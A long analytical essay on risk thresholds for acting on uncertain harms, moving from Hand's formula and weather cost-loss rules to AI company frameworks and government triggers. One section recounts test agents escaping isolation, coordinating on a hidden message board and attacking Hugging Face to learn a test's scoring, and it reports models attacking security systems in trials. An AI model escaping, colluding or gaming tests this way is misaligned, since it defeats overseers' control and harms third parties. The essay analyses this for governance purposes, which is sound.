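Hand later applied the same reasoning to revolution. A jury had convicted the leaders of the American Communist Party of conspiring to teach and advocate the violent overthrow of the government. Under the Supreme Court's rule at the time, the government could punish such speech only if it created a "clear and present danger". But prosecutors had offered no evidence of a present danger of revolution, according to the encyclopedia entry *Dennis v. United States*.

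Hand wrote the Second Circuit's opinion in *United States v. Dennis et al* (1950). He said the only question was how long a government that had discovered a conspiracy like the one in the case must wait. He then read "how imminent" as "how probable of execution", which turned a question about time into one about probability. Judges had to ask whether the gravity of the evil, "discounted by its improbability", justified the restriction on speech needed to avoid it.

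His evidence of probability came mostly from world events in 1948, such as the Soviet blockade of Berlin, and much less from anything the defendants were about to do. He considered whether public debate might weaken the party before it could strike, but thought debate was a suitable remedy only in ordinary times and against less formidable groups.

In *Dennis v. United States* (1951), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the convictions by six votes to two. Chief Justice Fred Vinson, writing for four justices, adopted Hand's test. He wrote that the government need not wait "until the putsch is about to be executed". He also rejected the revolution's chance of success as the criterion, because even a doomed attempt would do serious damage. This made the danger look more probable, since an attempt is always at least as likely as a success.

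*Dennis* shows the danger of applying Hand's test to very grave harms. If the feared evil is the destruction of the state, even a small probability can justify imprisoning people who have only taught and organised. In *Brandenburg*, the Court later required that lawless action be both imminent and likely before a state may punish advocacy. It still used Hand's test in 1976, when it struck down an order that stopped newspapers from reporting details of a murder case.

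### The cost-loss rule

Weather forecasters use Hand's inequality in a more convenient form. Suppose a protective step costs C and avoids a loss of L. Somebody who takes the step pays C, and somebody who does not should expect to lose p × L, where p is the probability of the bad weather. Taking the step is therefore cheaper when

```
C < p × L,     which is the same as     p > C ÷ L
```

In *Decisions, decisions…!*, Palmer and Richardson give the example of a precaution that costs a tenth of the loss it would prevent. A forecast user should take it whenever the forecast probability of that loss is above 10%.

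Each step therefore has its own threshold. In the table below, a killing counts as a loss of $10 million, roughly the value that American agencies put on preventing one death. The other costs are invented, and each step is assumed to prevent the killing.

| Step against a chatbot user | Cost | Justified if the chance of a killing is above |
|---|---|---|
| Staff read the chats | $10 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
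| The company closes the account | $100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Police visit the user | $5,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Police arrest him and he spends weeks in jail | $500,000 | 1 in 20 |

The steps that would do the least harm if mistaken come first because they need little evidence. Reversible steps do less harm than they appear to, since the harm stops when somebody discovers the mistake. For example, a company can reopen an account it closed by mistake, but a man who was wrongly jailed can't get back the weeks he spent there.

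The threshold for a police visit may seem alarmingly low. In the invented example of 500 million users, the software flagged 5,040 people, of whom 1 in 126 was a future attacker. On the table's figures, police should visit all 5,040. But a visit might stop only one attacker in five, which would raise the threshold to 1 in 400. The full cost of a visit also includes the harm done when users stop confiding in the chatbot. If that cost exceeded about $16,000, the rule would no longer support visiting everyone flagged.

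Having staff read the chats before anyone calls the police makes more sense. In the same example, reading the 5,040 flagged chats costs about $50,000 and cuts police visits from 5,040 to 286, which saves nearly $24 million. Staff wrongly clear four attackers, and a visit might have stopped one of them. If each attacker would kill one person, the expected harm from these errors is about $8 million. The review is still worthwhile because it saves more than that, though a company would find this hard to explain to a victim's family.

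False alarms also make people less likely to act on later warnings. Roulston and Smith (2004) added this effect to the cost-loss model for weather warnings and found that forecasters can do better by setting their warning threshold above C ÷ L. The same probably applies to police who receive many reports about harmless users.

The test's main moral weakness is that it adds up everyone's gains and losses regardless of who bears them. At an arrest threshold of 1 in 20, police would jail 19 harmless people for each attacker. The jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. Taken literally, his ratio requires about a 91% probability of guilt before punishment. A legislature can use the cost-loss rule for mild steps and still require something close to Blackstone's standard for jail.

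Suppose the rival state's project has a 2% chance of killing a million people within two years, a loss of $10 trillion on the same scale. The expected loss is then $200 billion. An export ban that costs $30 billion and halves the risk passes, because it avoids $100 billion of expected loss. A strike that would certainly end the project, but has a 10% chance of starting a war that kills a million people, fails because it adds an expected loss of $1 trillion to avoid one of $200 billion. It would pass only if the project's chance of killing a million people were above 10%.

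### A probability needs a period

A "10% chance of an attack" has no definite meaning without a time period, since it could refer to tonight or to the next fifty years. If the chance of harm is 1% in each month, given that none has yet occurred, the chance of harm within n months is 1 − 0.99^n.

| Period | Chance of harm | Does it reach 10%? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1% | No |
| 6 months | 5.9% | No |
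| 12 months | 11.4% | Yes |
| 24 months | 21.4% | Yes |
| 10 years | 70.1% | Yes |

A threat can fail a test of 10% probability within six months but pass a test of 10% probability within two years. Officials who agree on the facts can therefore justify either acting or waiting by choosing the period that suits them.

The cost-loss rule avoids this problem if officials measure the cost and the probability over the same period. With a possible loss of $10 billion, a 1% monthly chance means about $100 million of expected harm a month. A measure that costs $60 million a month is worthwhile whether officials add up six months or 24. For a measure with a single upfront cost, the right period is how long it will protect people. A $1 billion vaccine factory that would prevent the whole loss is worth building if it will be useful for two years (about $2.1 billion of expected harm avoided), but not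 for only six months (about $590 million).

The monthly chance of harm may also rise as AI improves. If it were 0.5% during the first year and 2% during the second, the chance of harm would be 3% over six months and 26% over two years. An official who assumed the early rate would continue would estimate the two-year risk at 11%.

Other industries include a time period in their risk limits. Behrens and Özcan report in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* that American nuclear operators must show that the risk of reactor core damage is below 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year. If all of the country's roughly 95 reactors were exactly at that limit, there would be about one such accident a century.

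*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) suggests that a 12-month period may fit companies' annual business cycle. It also notes that a biological weapon may take several years to develop, so a 12-month period could miss it, and that a shorter period calls for a stricter limit because it covers a smaller part of the total risk.

A limit also has to specify whose risk it covers. If ten developers each run a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, the chance that at least one of them does so is about 10%. Separate limits for different types of risk can also add up to a higher total. American regulators once set separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic gas and blast from a rocket launch, then replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined.

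### What a month of waiting costs

Suppose again that the possible loss is $10 billion and the chance of harm is 1% a month. Each month of delay costs about $100 million in expected harm, so waiting makes sense only if decision-makers are likely to learn something worth more than that during the month.

Suppose a government thinks the alarm is equally likely to be real or false, and that a month of tests would show which. The 1% monthly risk is then an average of 2% if the danger is real and zero if it is not. The only available measure costs $1 billion, removes the danger immediately and cannot be undone.

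| | Act now | Wait a month, then act only if the alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| Measure costing $1 billion | $1 billion | $100 million + half of $1 billion = $600 million |
| Measure costing $150 million | $150 million | $100 million + half of $150 million = $175 million |

The government should wait before taking the expensive measure but take the cheap one at once. In general, waiting pays if

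```
chance that the month exposes a false alarm × cost of the measure
        > expected harm during the month
```

In this example, waiting breaks even for a measure that costs $200 million. If the tests had only a 5% chance of exposing a false alarm, waiting would save $50 million on the $1 billion measure but cost $100 million, so the government should act now.

Weather forecasters face the same choice, because tomorrow's forecast of a weekend storm is usually better than today's. *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast* (2020) extends the cost-loss model to cover it. In the extended model, whether to wait should depend partly on the benefit of deciding now and partly on how the forecast's skill improves.

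The calculation assumes the measure will work as well next month as today. For the state considering an 18-month export ban, this stops being true at month 6, the date the last-opportunity test gives. But an expected-harm test can justify acting sooner, because the harm might arrive earlier than expected and a measure with few downsides may not be worth postponing.

A developer can often reduce the risk while it waits. If it holds back a finished model during a month of tests, it loses a month's sales, but the public avoids most of the $100 million in expected harm. A state watching a secret foreign project has no similar way to reduce the risk while it waits.

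### Money released before a flood

Aid agencies have used forecasts to decide in advance when they will act. In July 2020 a United Nations emergency fund released about $5 million for people living along the Jamuna river in Bangladesh before the monsoon flood peaked. The agencies had agreed to get ready if a forecast about ten days ahead showed a more than 50% chance of a flow so high that it occurs about once in five years, and to distribute the aid if a Bangladeshi forecast five days ahead showed the river rising well above the official danger level.

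The first trigger names an event, a probability and a lead time, so nobody has to argue about what "imminent" means while the water is rising. The agencies also matched their actions to the strength of the evidence. They used an early, uncertain forecast only to prepare, and sent out the cash after a later, more reliable one. They accepted that some of the preparation would be wasted.

The economist Ashley Pople and colleagues compared households that received the early cash with similar ones that did not. Those with the money were about a third less likely to go a day without eating during the flood.

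A trigger for AI could have the same parts. The AI figures below are invented.

| Part of the trigger | Flood in Bangladesh | Dangerous biology model |
|---|---|---|
| Event | River flow reaches a one-in-five-year level | Anyone can download a model that helps amateurs make a virus |
| Probability | Above 50% | Above 10% |
| Lead time | About 10 days | 12 months |
| Agreed step | Agencies prepare staff and supplies | The government starts building a vaccine factory |

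The AI trigger can have a lower probability because an unneeded factory costs far less than an epidemic. Its weakness is that the forecast is hard to check. River forecasters can use years of measurements to see how often their 50% forecasts come true, but nobody has a comparable record for dangerous AI models. The nearest equivalent is the lag of four to seven months before open-weight models match closed ones at hacking. After a worrying test of a closed model, officials can estimate roughly when open-weight models will be able to do the same, much as a high reading upstream lets them estimate when a flood will arrive.

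### Risk thresholds for AI companies

Koessler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI define a risk threshold as a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that a company or regulator will accept. For example, a company might require that a model add no more than a stated number of percentage points to the chance that criminals do a certain amount of economic damage. Companies mostly use capability thresholds instead, because testers can measure what a model can do more reliably than they can estimate what people will do with it.

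Koessler and colleagues recommend that a company first decide how much risk is acceptable, then model how a harm could come about, and finally work out the level of AI ability at which the risk would exceed that limit. They think the risk estimate should inform the decision but not settle it, at least until estimates become more reliable.

A limit set in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it has found is acceptable. It also lets the company compare different kinds of danger. The limit should apply to the absolute increase in risk, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

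British regulators combine a fixed limit with a weighing test. For a nuclear plant, they treat a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. In between, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. This amounts to Hand's formula with a multiplier that favours safety:

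```
take the precaution if:   B < k × P × L      (with k greater than 1)
```

This combination would suit AI developers better than the plain formula. The fixed limit protects people from large risks that a company might otherwise impose on them because a product is very profitable, and the weighing test stops the company from doing only the minimum.

But choosing the limit is a value judgment. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. In his *Dennis* opinion, Hand similarly treated the probability of an evil as a question of fact, but weighing it against the repression as a choice between interests, which legislatures ordinarily make.

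AI companies now make much of that choice. Behrens and Özcan found that in the nuclear, food, drug and aviation industries, governments commonly set the acceptable level of risk and businesses must show that they meet it, whereas AI relies mainly on self-governance. Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate bodies to set the limits. A developer is well placed to estimate what its model adds to P, but it has an interest in a low value of k.

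### A price for AI-assisted hacking

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (July 2026) tries to put numbers into such a test. For each kind of attack, it multiplies the number of attempts a year by the chance of success and the harm per success, then adds up the extra harm that AI causes. Phishing for passwords shows the method:

```
attempts without AI               80 million a year
extra attempts because of AI      20%, or 16 million
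chance that an attempt succeeds   12%
harm per success                  $10,000
added harm                        16 million × 0.12 × $10,000 = $19.2 billion a year
```

The calculation covers ten kinds of attack and starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year. If the public could use a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview through the developer's servers, the added harm would be $67.9 billion a year. The proposed reference point is $1 billion, taken from California's SB 53. To get below it, a developer would have to reduce criminals' effective access to about 1.5% (1 ÷ 67.9) of what public release would give them.

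| How people get access | Added harm a year |
|---|---|
| Anyone can download the model | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone can use it on the developer's servers | $67.9 billion |
| The same, with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Only vetted customers can use it | $0.32 billion |
| Only the developer's staff can use it | Less than $0.01 billion |

The method shows that the same model can be far above the limit or below it, depending on who can use it. But the researchers guessed the figures for restricted access, the extra attempts and their success rates. The paper presents these guesses as illustrations and targets for auditors, and it leaves out AI's benefit to defenders. Its most secure conclusion is that public release exceeds $1 billion, even if cybercrime costs only $100 billion a year.

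The $1 billion reference is also a poor fit because SB 53 uses that sum for the damage from a single incident, while the paper's calculation adds up a year of mostly small crimes. On the paper's figures, a model that never completed the UK's simulated network attack would still add about $49.9 billion of harm a year, nearly all of it from phishing, fraud and other common attacks. If the estimate is right, society already tolerates far more than $1 billion of added harm from much weaker models. If it is too high, the 1.5% target is too strict. In both cases, the dollar figure does little to distinguish dangerous models from ordinary ones. The paper justifies its proposed hacking trigger separately, by a test of the model's ability.

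The paper sets no limit for biological weapons. It divides an attack into six stages, from choosing an agent to avoiding detection, and would multiply the chances of success at each. Some stages offer alternatives, which raises the overall chance of success. If either of two routes would work and each has a 20% chance, the chance of getting through that stage is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8, or 36%, if the routes are independent. But there have been almost no sophisticated biological attacks in modern times, so experts have little to check their estimates against.

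For AI that speeds up AI research, the paper proposes a limit on the speed of progress instead of estimating harm. A model would cross this limit by making progress at least five times faster than the past trend for at least three months. By the paper's measure, Mythos Preview reached about 2.7 times the trend.

Two reviews from 2026 suggest that these difficulties are general. The European Union's Code of Practice tells developers to use "state of the art" risk modelling methods, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop of 22 experts, found no agreement on what those methods are. Nuclear engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail and estimate the probability of each, but nobody can make such a list for a system that millions of people use for their own purposes.

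*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) distinguishes three kinds of problem. In the first, scientists disagree. In the second, AI companies' practices conflict with established risk management. In the third, companies fail to do what everyone agrees they should. More research would help mostly with the first kind. Regulators could address the third kind now.

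### Probabilities that nobody can measure

Koessler and colleagues consider unreliable estimates the main argument against risk thresholds. The hacking calculation, for example, puts a Mythos-level model's chance of completing a certain type of network attack at 60%, based on six successes in ten attempts in a later AISI evaluation. Multiplying separate estimates for each phase of the attack gives 8.4% for the same probability, about a seventh as much.

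One reply is that a government's decisions imply a probability even if it refuses to estimate one. If it declines to spend $100 million to prevent a $10 billion loss, it is acting as if the chance of the loss were below 1%. A rough range is also enough for many decisions. The 2025 biorisk survey produced two estimates, 0.3% and 1.5%, of the yearly chance of an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. If each life is valued at $10 million, the expected loss is at least $3 billion a year on the lower estimate and $15 billion on the higher.

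| Yearly cost of a measure that halves the risk | At 0.3% (worth $1.5 billion) | At 1.5% (worth $7.5 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | Worthwhile | Worthwhile |
| $5 billion | Too expensive | Worthwhile |
| $20 billion | Too expensive | Too expensive |

The government can approve the cheapest measure and reject the most expensive without settling the dispute. Only the decision on the middle measure depends on which figure is right, so better evidence would be worth paying for there.

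Nuclear power offers a more hopeful precedent. Experts at the 2025 AI Action Summit discussed why AI cannot yet have limits like those for reactors and aircraft, since AI systems change constantly and there are few past accidents to learn from. But according to a summary of the meeting, also called *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, some participants objected that the nuclear industry was still new when discussion of its thresholds began. The comparison is limited because nobody can test a terrorist's intentions thousands of times, as engineers could with a reactor's pumps and valves.

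The experts also warned that a precise number can conceal a value judgement, which is a reason to publish the range and assumptions along with the number.

### Tiny chances of vast harm

An expected-harm test can justify almost anything if the possible harm is large enough. The philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrated this in 2009 with an unarmed mugger who tells Blaise Pascal that he has magical powers and will give him an enormous amount of happy life in return for his wallet. Pascal thinks this is almost certainly a lie, but the mugger can keep raising the offer until the expected value favours handing over the wallet.

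Human extinction is a realistic example of the mugger's argument. Eight billion lives valued at $10 million each come to $80,000 trillion, without counting future generations. A 1 in a billion chance of extinction is therefore an expected loss of $80 million, and a 1 in a million chance is an expected loss of $80 billion. Nobody can tell these two chances apart using evidence about AI, yet the second would justify spending a thousand times as much.

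A common answer is to ignore probabilities below some minimum, as regulators do when they treat a 1 in a million yearly risk of death as broadly acceptable. That prevents the worst abuses, but anyone can divide a large risk into pieces that each fall below the minimum, so the minimum has to apply to the combined risk from all developers.

A probability test is better when it counts the small chances of disaster from acting as well as from not acting. A strike on a rival's data centre might prevent an extinction that has a 1 in a million chance of happening, but it might also start a nuclear war, and the chance of that is surely higher. Drastic measures often fail once these risks are included, while mild ones such as AI testing and incident reporting usually pass because they have few ways to cause a catastrophe.

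The Pascal's mugging objection also has limited force against many warnings about AI, because the people giving them do not claim that the chance of disaster is tiny. Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI goes very badly might be wrong, but a reader who thinks it ten times too high would still put the chance at 2.5%. The dispute is then about the evidence for the estimate.

### Estimates bent to suit

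A company that may release its model only if the estimated risk is low has an incentive to underestimate that risk, and small adjustments are enough to do so. If an attack has five stages and each has a 50% chance of success, the whole attack has a 3.1% chance. An assessor who puts each stage at 40% instead cuts the estimate to 1.0% without any single figure looking dishonest.

Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check companies' estimates or require companies to use outside assessors. They also suggest giving each stage to a different assessor, so that none of them sees how a figure affects the result. This helps against deliberate manipulation, but a company that chooses all the assessors may choose people who have similar biases.

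Governments that want to act have the opposite incentive. They can exaggerate the probability, as American agencies did (perhaps sincerely) with Iraq's weapons in 2002, or define the harm more broadly, as Vinson did when he counted even a doomed revolt as the evil to prevent. Outside checks are hardest when the evidence is secret. A state that uses intelligence reports to estimate the danger of a rival's project cannot publish them, and its officials' careers may depend on the estimate. The expected-harm test is therefore least trustworthy for the most drastic steps, and a state considering a strike should also have to pass Schmitt's stricter test for striking first.

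Regulators could test companies' risk teams on events that happen often. A team could forecast how many users will get past its company's safeguards next quarter, or how well the next model will do on a hacking test, and publish the forecasts before the results arrive. A good record would not prove that the team is right about epidemics, but if its forecasts were consistently too low, that would be a good reason to raise its estimate of the larger risk.

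## Triggers based on what a model can do

A capability trigger depends only on what an AI system can do, so a developer may have to act long before anyone plans to misuse the system. The leading AI companies have used such triggers since 2023, and the European Union has included a version in its guidance for the most capable models.

### How the trigger works

The developer first names a dangerous ability, such as guiding someone with little training through making a biological weapon. It then designs tests for that ability and chooses a warning level, a test result some way short of the real danger. Finally, it commits to particular safeguards, or to a halt, for any model that reaches that level.

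The warning level has to be low enough to allow for both the wait until the next test and the time it takes to build the safeguards. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company aimed for a sixfold buffer in its first policy, from September 2023. A model at the warning level would need about six times as much "effective compute" (computing power, adjusted for better algorithms) to become dangerous. Anthropic planned to test again at least every time effective compute had grown fourfold. A model that just missed the warning level could therefore grow fourfold before its next test and still need a further 1.5-fold increase to become dangerous.

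The length of that last gap depends on the pace of progress. Anthropic's current policy gives ninefold annual growth in effective compute as an example of a normal pace, at which the gap would close in under ten weeks. If progress ran twice as fast, effective compute would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year, and the gap would close in under five weeks.

```
required buffer = g^(T + R)

g = yearly growth in effective compute
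T = longest time between tests, in years
R = time needed to build the safeguards, in years

Tests every 3 months, safeguards built in 6 months:
  normal pace (g = 9)     9^0.75  = about 5-fold
  double pace (g = 81)    81^0.75 = 27-fold
```

If the pace of AI progress doubles, the buffer needed is squared, so a warning level that is low enough one year may be too high the next. Anthropic dropped its sixfold buffer in October 2024 because it thought the science of testing was too immature for it to determine how large a buffer should be.

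### Karnofsky's tripwires

The first company frameworks barely explained why they listed some abilities and left out others. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), Holden Karnofsky tried to explain these choices. Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president and later joined the company, described the frameworks as "if-then commitments": if a model has ability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and must delay deployment or development if it needs more time.

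He called the abilities tripwires and proposed tests for choosing them. There must be a plausible account of how the ability would lead to harm. Without safeguards, the ability should create a nontrivial chance of more than $100 billion in damage or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion. It should also be likely to emerge fairly soon. The safeguards should be hard to build, because a developer can adopt easy ones without a trigger, as soon as the risk seems faintly plausible.

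AI-assisted fraud shows what the damage test leaves out. Early cases would push banks to spend more on detecting fraud, probably with the same kind of AI, before losses became enormous. Karnofsky kept six abilities:

- advising a nonexpert on making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon
- helping a moderately resourced state to make far more damaging ones
- making professional persuasion much more cost-effective
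- greatly strengthening the hacking operations of such a state
- greatly speeding up the discovery or use of valuable software flaws
- automating AI research, or greatly speeding it up

He also wanted developers to design "limit evals", the hardest tests they could run within about a year. For biological weapons, a model might have to coach an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making such a weapon. If the model passes, the developer has no practical way left to show that it lacks the ability, and Karnofsky thought the developer should then act as though the model probably has it.

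### Anthropic's thresholds

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force since 8 July 2026, lists four thresholds.

| Threshold | What the model could do | What Anthropic plans to do |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use one | Keep or improve its current request filters and security controls |
| New chemical or biological weapons | Replace the scarce specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit | Extend those protections to more uses and advise policymakers on detection |
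| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Commit sabotage that irreversibly raises the odds of a global catastrophe | Report on abilities, monitoring and risk every three to six months |
| Automated research | Replace all of the company's research staff at up to five times their cost, or double the pace of AI progress | Log all critical AI development, pursue much stronger security and get an outside review |

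A separate column lists Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry, which are stricter than its own commitments. At the research threshold, for example, Anthropic recommends that every developer be able to make a strong argument that even teams backed by leading states could not use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic does not promise to meet that standard alone.

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, earlier versions committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026. It argued that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose influence and the ability to do safety research.

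Anthropic now promises to delay if it has a clear lead with a model that has crossed the research threshold, or if every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety. When rivals are close and some are careless, it promises only to "strongly consider" pausing. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the result a plan of action rather than a set of commitments.

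Anthropic's argument about competitors is reasonable, but following it removes the binding trigger when developers have the strongest reason to cut corners. The company has since held models back, including in November, though no rule required it to. Outsiders can therefore learn from the policy what Anthropic worries about, but much less about when it will stop.

### OpenAI's two levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires a model that reaches the High level to have adequate safeguards before the company deploys it. A model that reaches the Critical level must also have adequate safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

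In hacking, a model is Critical if it can, without human help, find unknown security holes of every severity level in many well-protected real systems and write working attacks on them. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

OpenAI acted on Astra in August 2026, before it had proof of either ability, and then tested further. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can write attacks on known flaws, but those flaws might have been in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra far outperformed its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unreported flaws.

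```
6 August      OpenAI cannot rule out Critical ability
7 August      It announces this and pauses work that falls short of new security rules
28 August     It restarts a large training run that it had held back
1 September   It rates Astra Critical
3 September   It releases Astra, with limits on help with hacking
```

OpenAI released Astra four weeks after the first alarm, based on the release date in its *Safety overview* (2026), and it alone decided when the safeguards were good enough. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining requests, about one in twelve, got past the model, although filters and monitoring might have caught some of them.

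### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, offers a way to comply. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but a company that does not sign must show in other ways that it complies.

The Code names four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. For each, a signatory defines measurable tiers based on what a model can do, and at least one must be a tier that its current models have not reached. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document from the Preparedness Framework, has tiers for the same four risks.

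A signatory must also leave a safety margin that reflects how wrong its tests and safeguards could be. For example, past tests may have underestimated models by as much as 15 points because testers failed to draw out everything the models could do. If a tier begins at a score of 80, the signatory should then treat a score of 65 as reaching it.

The Code also asks signatories to estimate when they will have a model above the highest tier they have already reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they must explain their assumptions. A developer can compare this estimate with the time it needs to build safeguards. If it expects to reach the next tier in four to ten months and needs six months for that work, it should start at once.

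These estimates will often be wrong, as AISI's forecast about its hardest test network was, but a regulator can compare last year's estimate with what happened and ask for a larger margin from a company that keeps being surprised. The Code's main weakness is that each company still defines its own tiers, so two developers with equally dangerous models may reach their next tiers at different times.

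### Washington's triggers

The US executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, so the timing depends on the release date rather than on what a model can do. If OpenAI had allowed the full 30 days for Astra, government testers would have started on 4 August, two days before the company concluded that it could not rule out Critical ability. A month may be enough to find such a problem, but not to fix one that needs new safeguards.

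In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. The models' abilities had not changed, but other companies had reportedly warned that users could get round the safeguards. The trigger was therefore a dangerous ability combined with safeguards that seemed to have failed.

The order disclaims a licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the government now has a licensing system in practice. OpenAI, for instance, at first limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Information reported that the administration was refusing in early November to release information about the testing framework. Officials may have good security reasons for withholding it, but a developer cannot prepare safeguards for a threshold it doesn't know,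 and preparation is the main benefit of Karnofsky's if-then commitments.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI news site Transformer, compares the three major proposals from members of Congress, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so developers would know less in advance about what might lead the regulator to block a model. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a company to get approval before releasing an advanced model, even if its tests found nothing alarming.

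The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Because the trigger would be the speed of progress, the limit could apply before any model had a specified dangerous ability. Most of the measures would take 18 months to start. At the double pace in Anthropic's example, effective compute would grow more than 700-fold in that time.

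### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, on AI agents it believed were isolated. The agents escaped and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* describes an attack lasting several days. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how OpenAI scored the test.

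An imminence rule that allows action only when harm is near would have applied only once the agents began to coordinate or attack, and only if somebody was watching. OpenAI acknowledges in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring had not covered every training and testing run in which models used tools. Its new system is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. If the alert is serious, staff have another 30 minutes to show that it is false, and are expected to pause the activity if they cannot. A response within an hour could have stopped most of an attack that lasted days. The monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it covers.

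A fixed window would not have helped, because nobody expected an attack on any date. An expected-harm test might have helped if OpenAI had measured how likely its agents were to misbehave, but it did so only afterwards. In a simulation of the test environment, it planted tempting targets to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its safeguards off, tried to reach the targets in 56% of the tests. If OpenAI had had a figure like that in June, it would have been easy to decide to isolate the agents properly.

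Capability triggers were already in force, but they left a gap for models in testing that were rated below Critical. The model that broke out was unreleased and was not Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical, so the one that broke out was High at most. At that level, the framework did not require safeguards until deployment, and this model was still in testing.

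| Rule | Would it have applied before the break-in? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's Critical level | No, because OpenAI first gave a model that rating in September |
| OpenAI's High level | Only if OpenAI had been about to deploy the model |
| A High level that also required strict isolation during testing | Yes, from February, when OpenAI first deployed a model it treated as High in hacking |
| Government access or approval before release (June order, MONITOR Act) | Only if a release had been near |
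| Government evaluators inside the company (SAFE AI Act) | Possibly, if they had noticed the gaps in monitoring |

OpenAI had set the warning level low enough but attached the wrong safeguard to it, so a modest change to its rule would have required better isolation about five months before the attack.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. Foreseeability does not depend on whether a model has crossed a company's own risk threshold. The High rating may help the state, because it shows that OpenAI knew by February that its models were strong at hacking. OpenAI has also said that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident, which suggests that the company already had an effective precaution and did not use it in the test. OpenAI can answer that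 testers must switch safeguards off to measure what a model can do, and that nobody had seen hundreds of agents cooperate this way before.

OpenAI has since moved away from relying on capability levels alone. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal use and public release, and requires a safety review before each move to the next stage. A model has to pass these reviews whatever its rating, so they would have covered the period that the old framework left open. OpenAI also now trains its frontier models without live internet access.

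### Safety through lack of ability

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the danger from misaligned models was low because the models were unlikely to have strong covert abilities, severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and the company's safeguards would probably have limited the damage. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this case for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave much less credit to the safeguards and the alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

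The review drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it removed nothing.

The argument that a model is safe because it is unable to do harm is a good one while it holds, since a model that cannot sabotage a company unnoticed will not do so whatever its motives. But the argument weakens with each new model, and other arguments have to be ready when it fails. Anthropic accepts this in its policy, which allows a safety case to "rely heavily on capability limitations" at first and then calls for evidence about monitoring and behaviour. A capability trigger is useful because it sets a deadline for that evidence. If METR is right that the present evidence is poor, Anthropic should use the months before the next threshold to gather better evidence.

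### Ability and risk

The most common objection to these triggers is that a model's abilities alone do not determine the risk it poses. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* argues that analysts should examine the actual pathways to a catastrophe, and that new dangers are likely to look more like old ones than either alarmists or their critics admit. A Critical rating does not show who would attack, whether they could get access to the model, or how fast defenders would fix the vulnerabilities.

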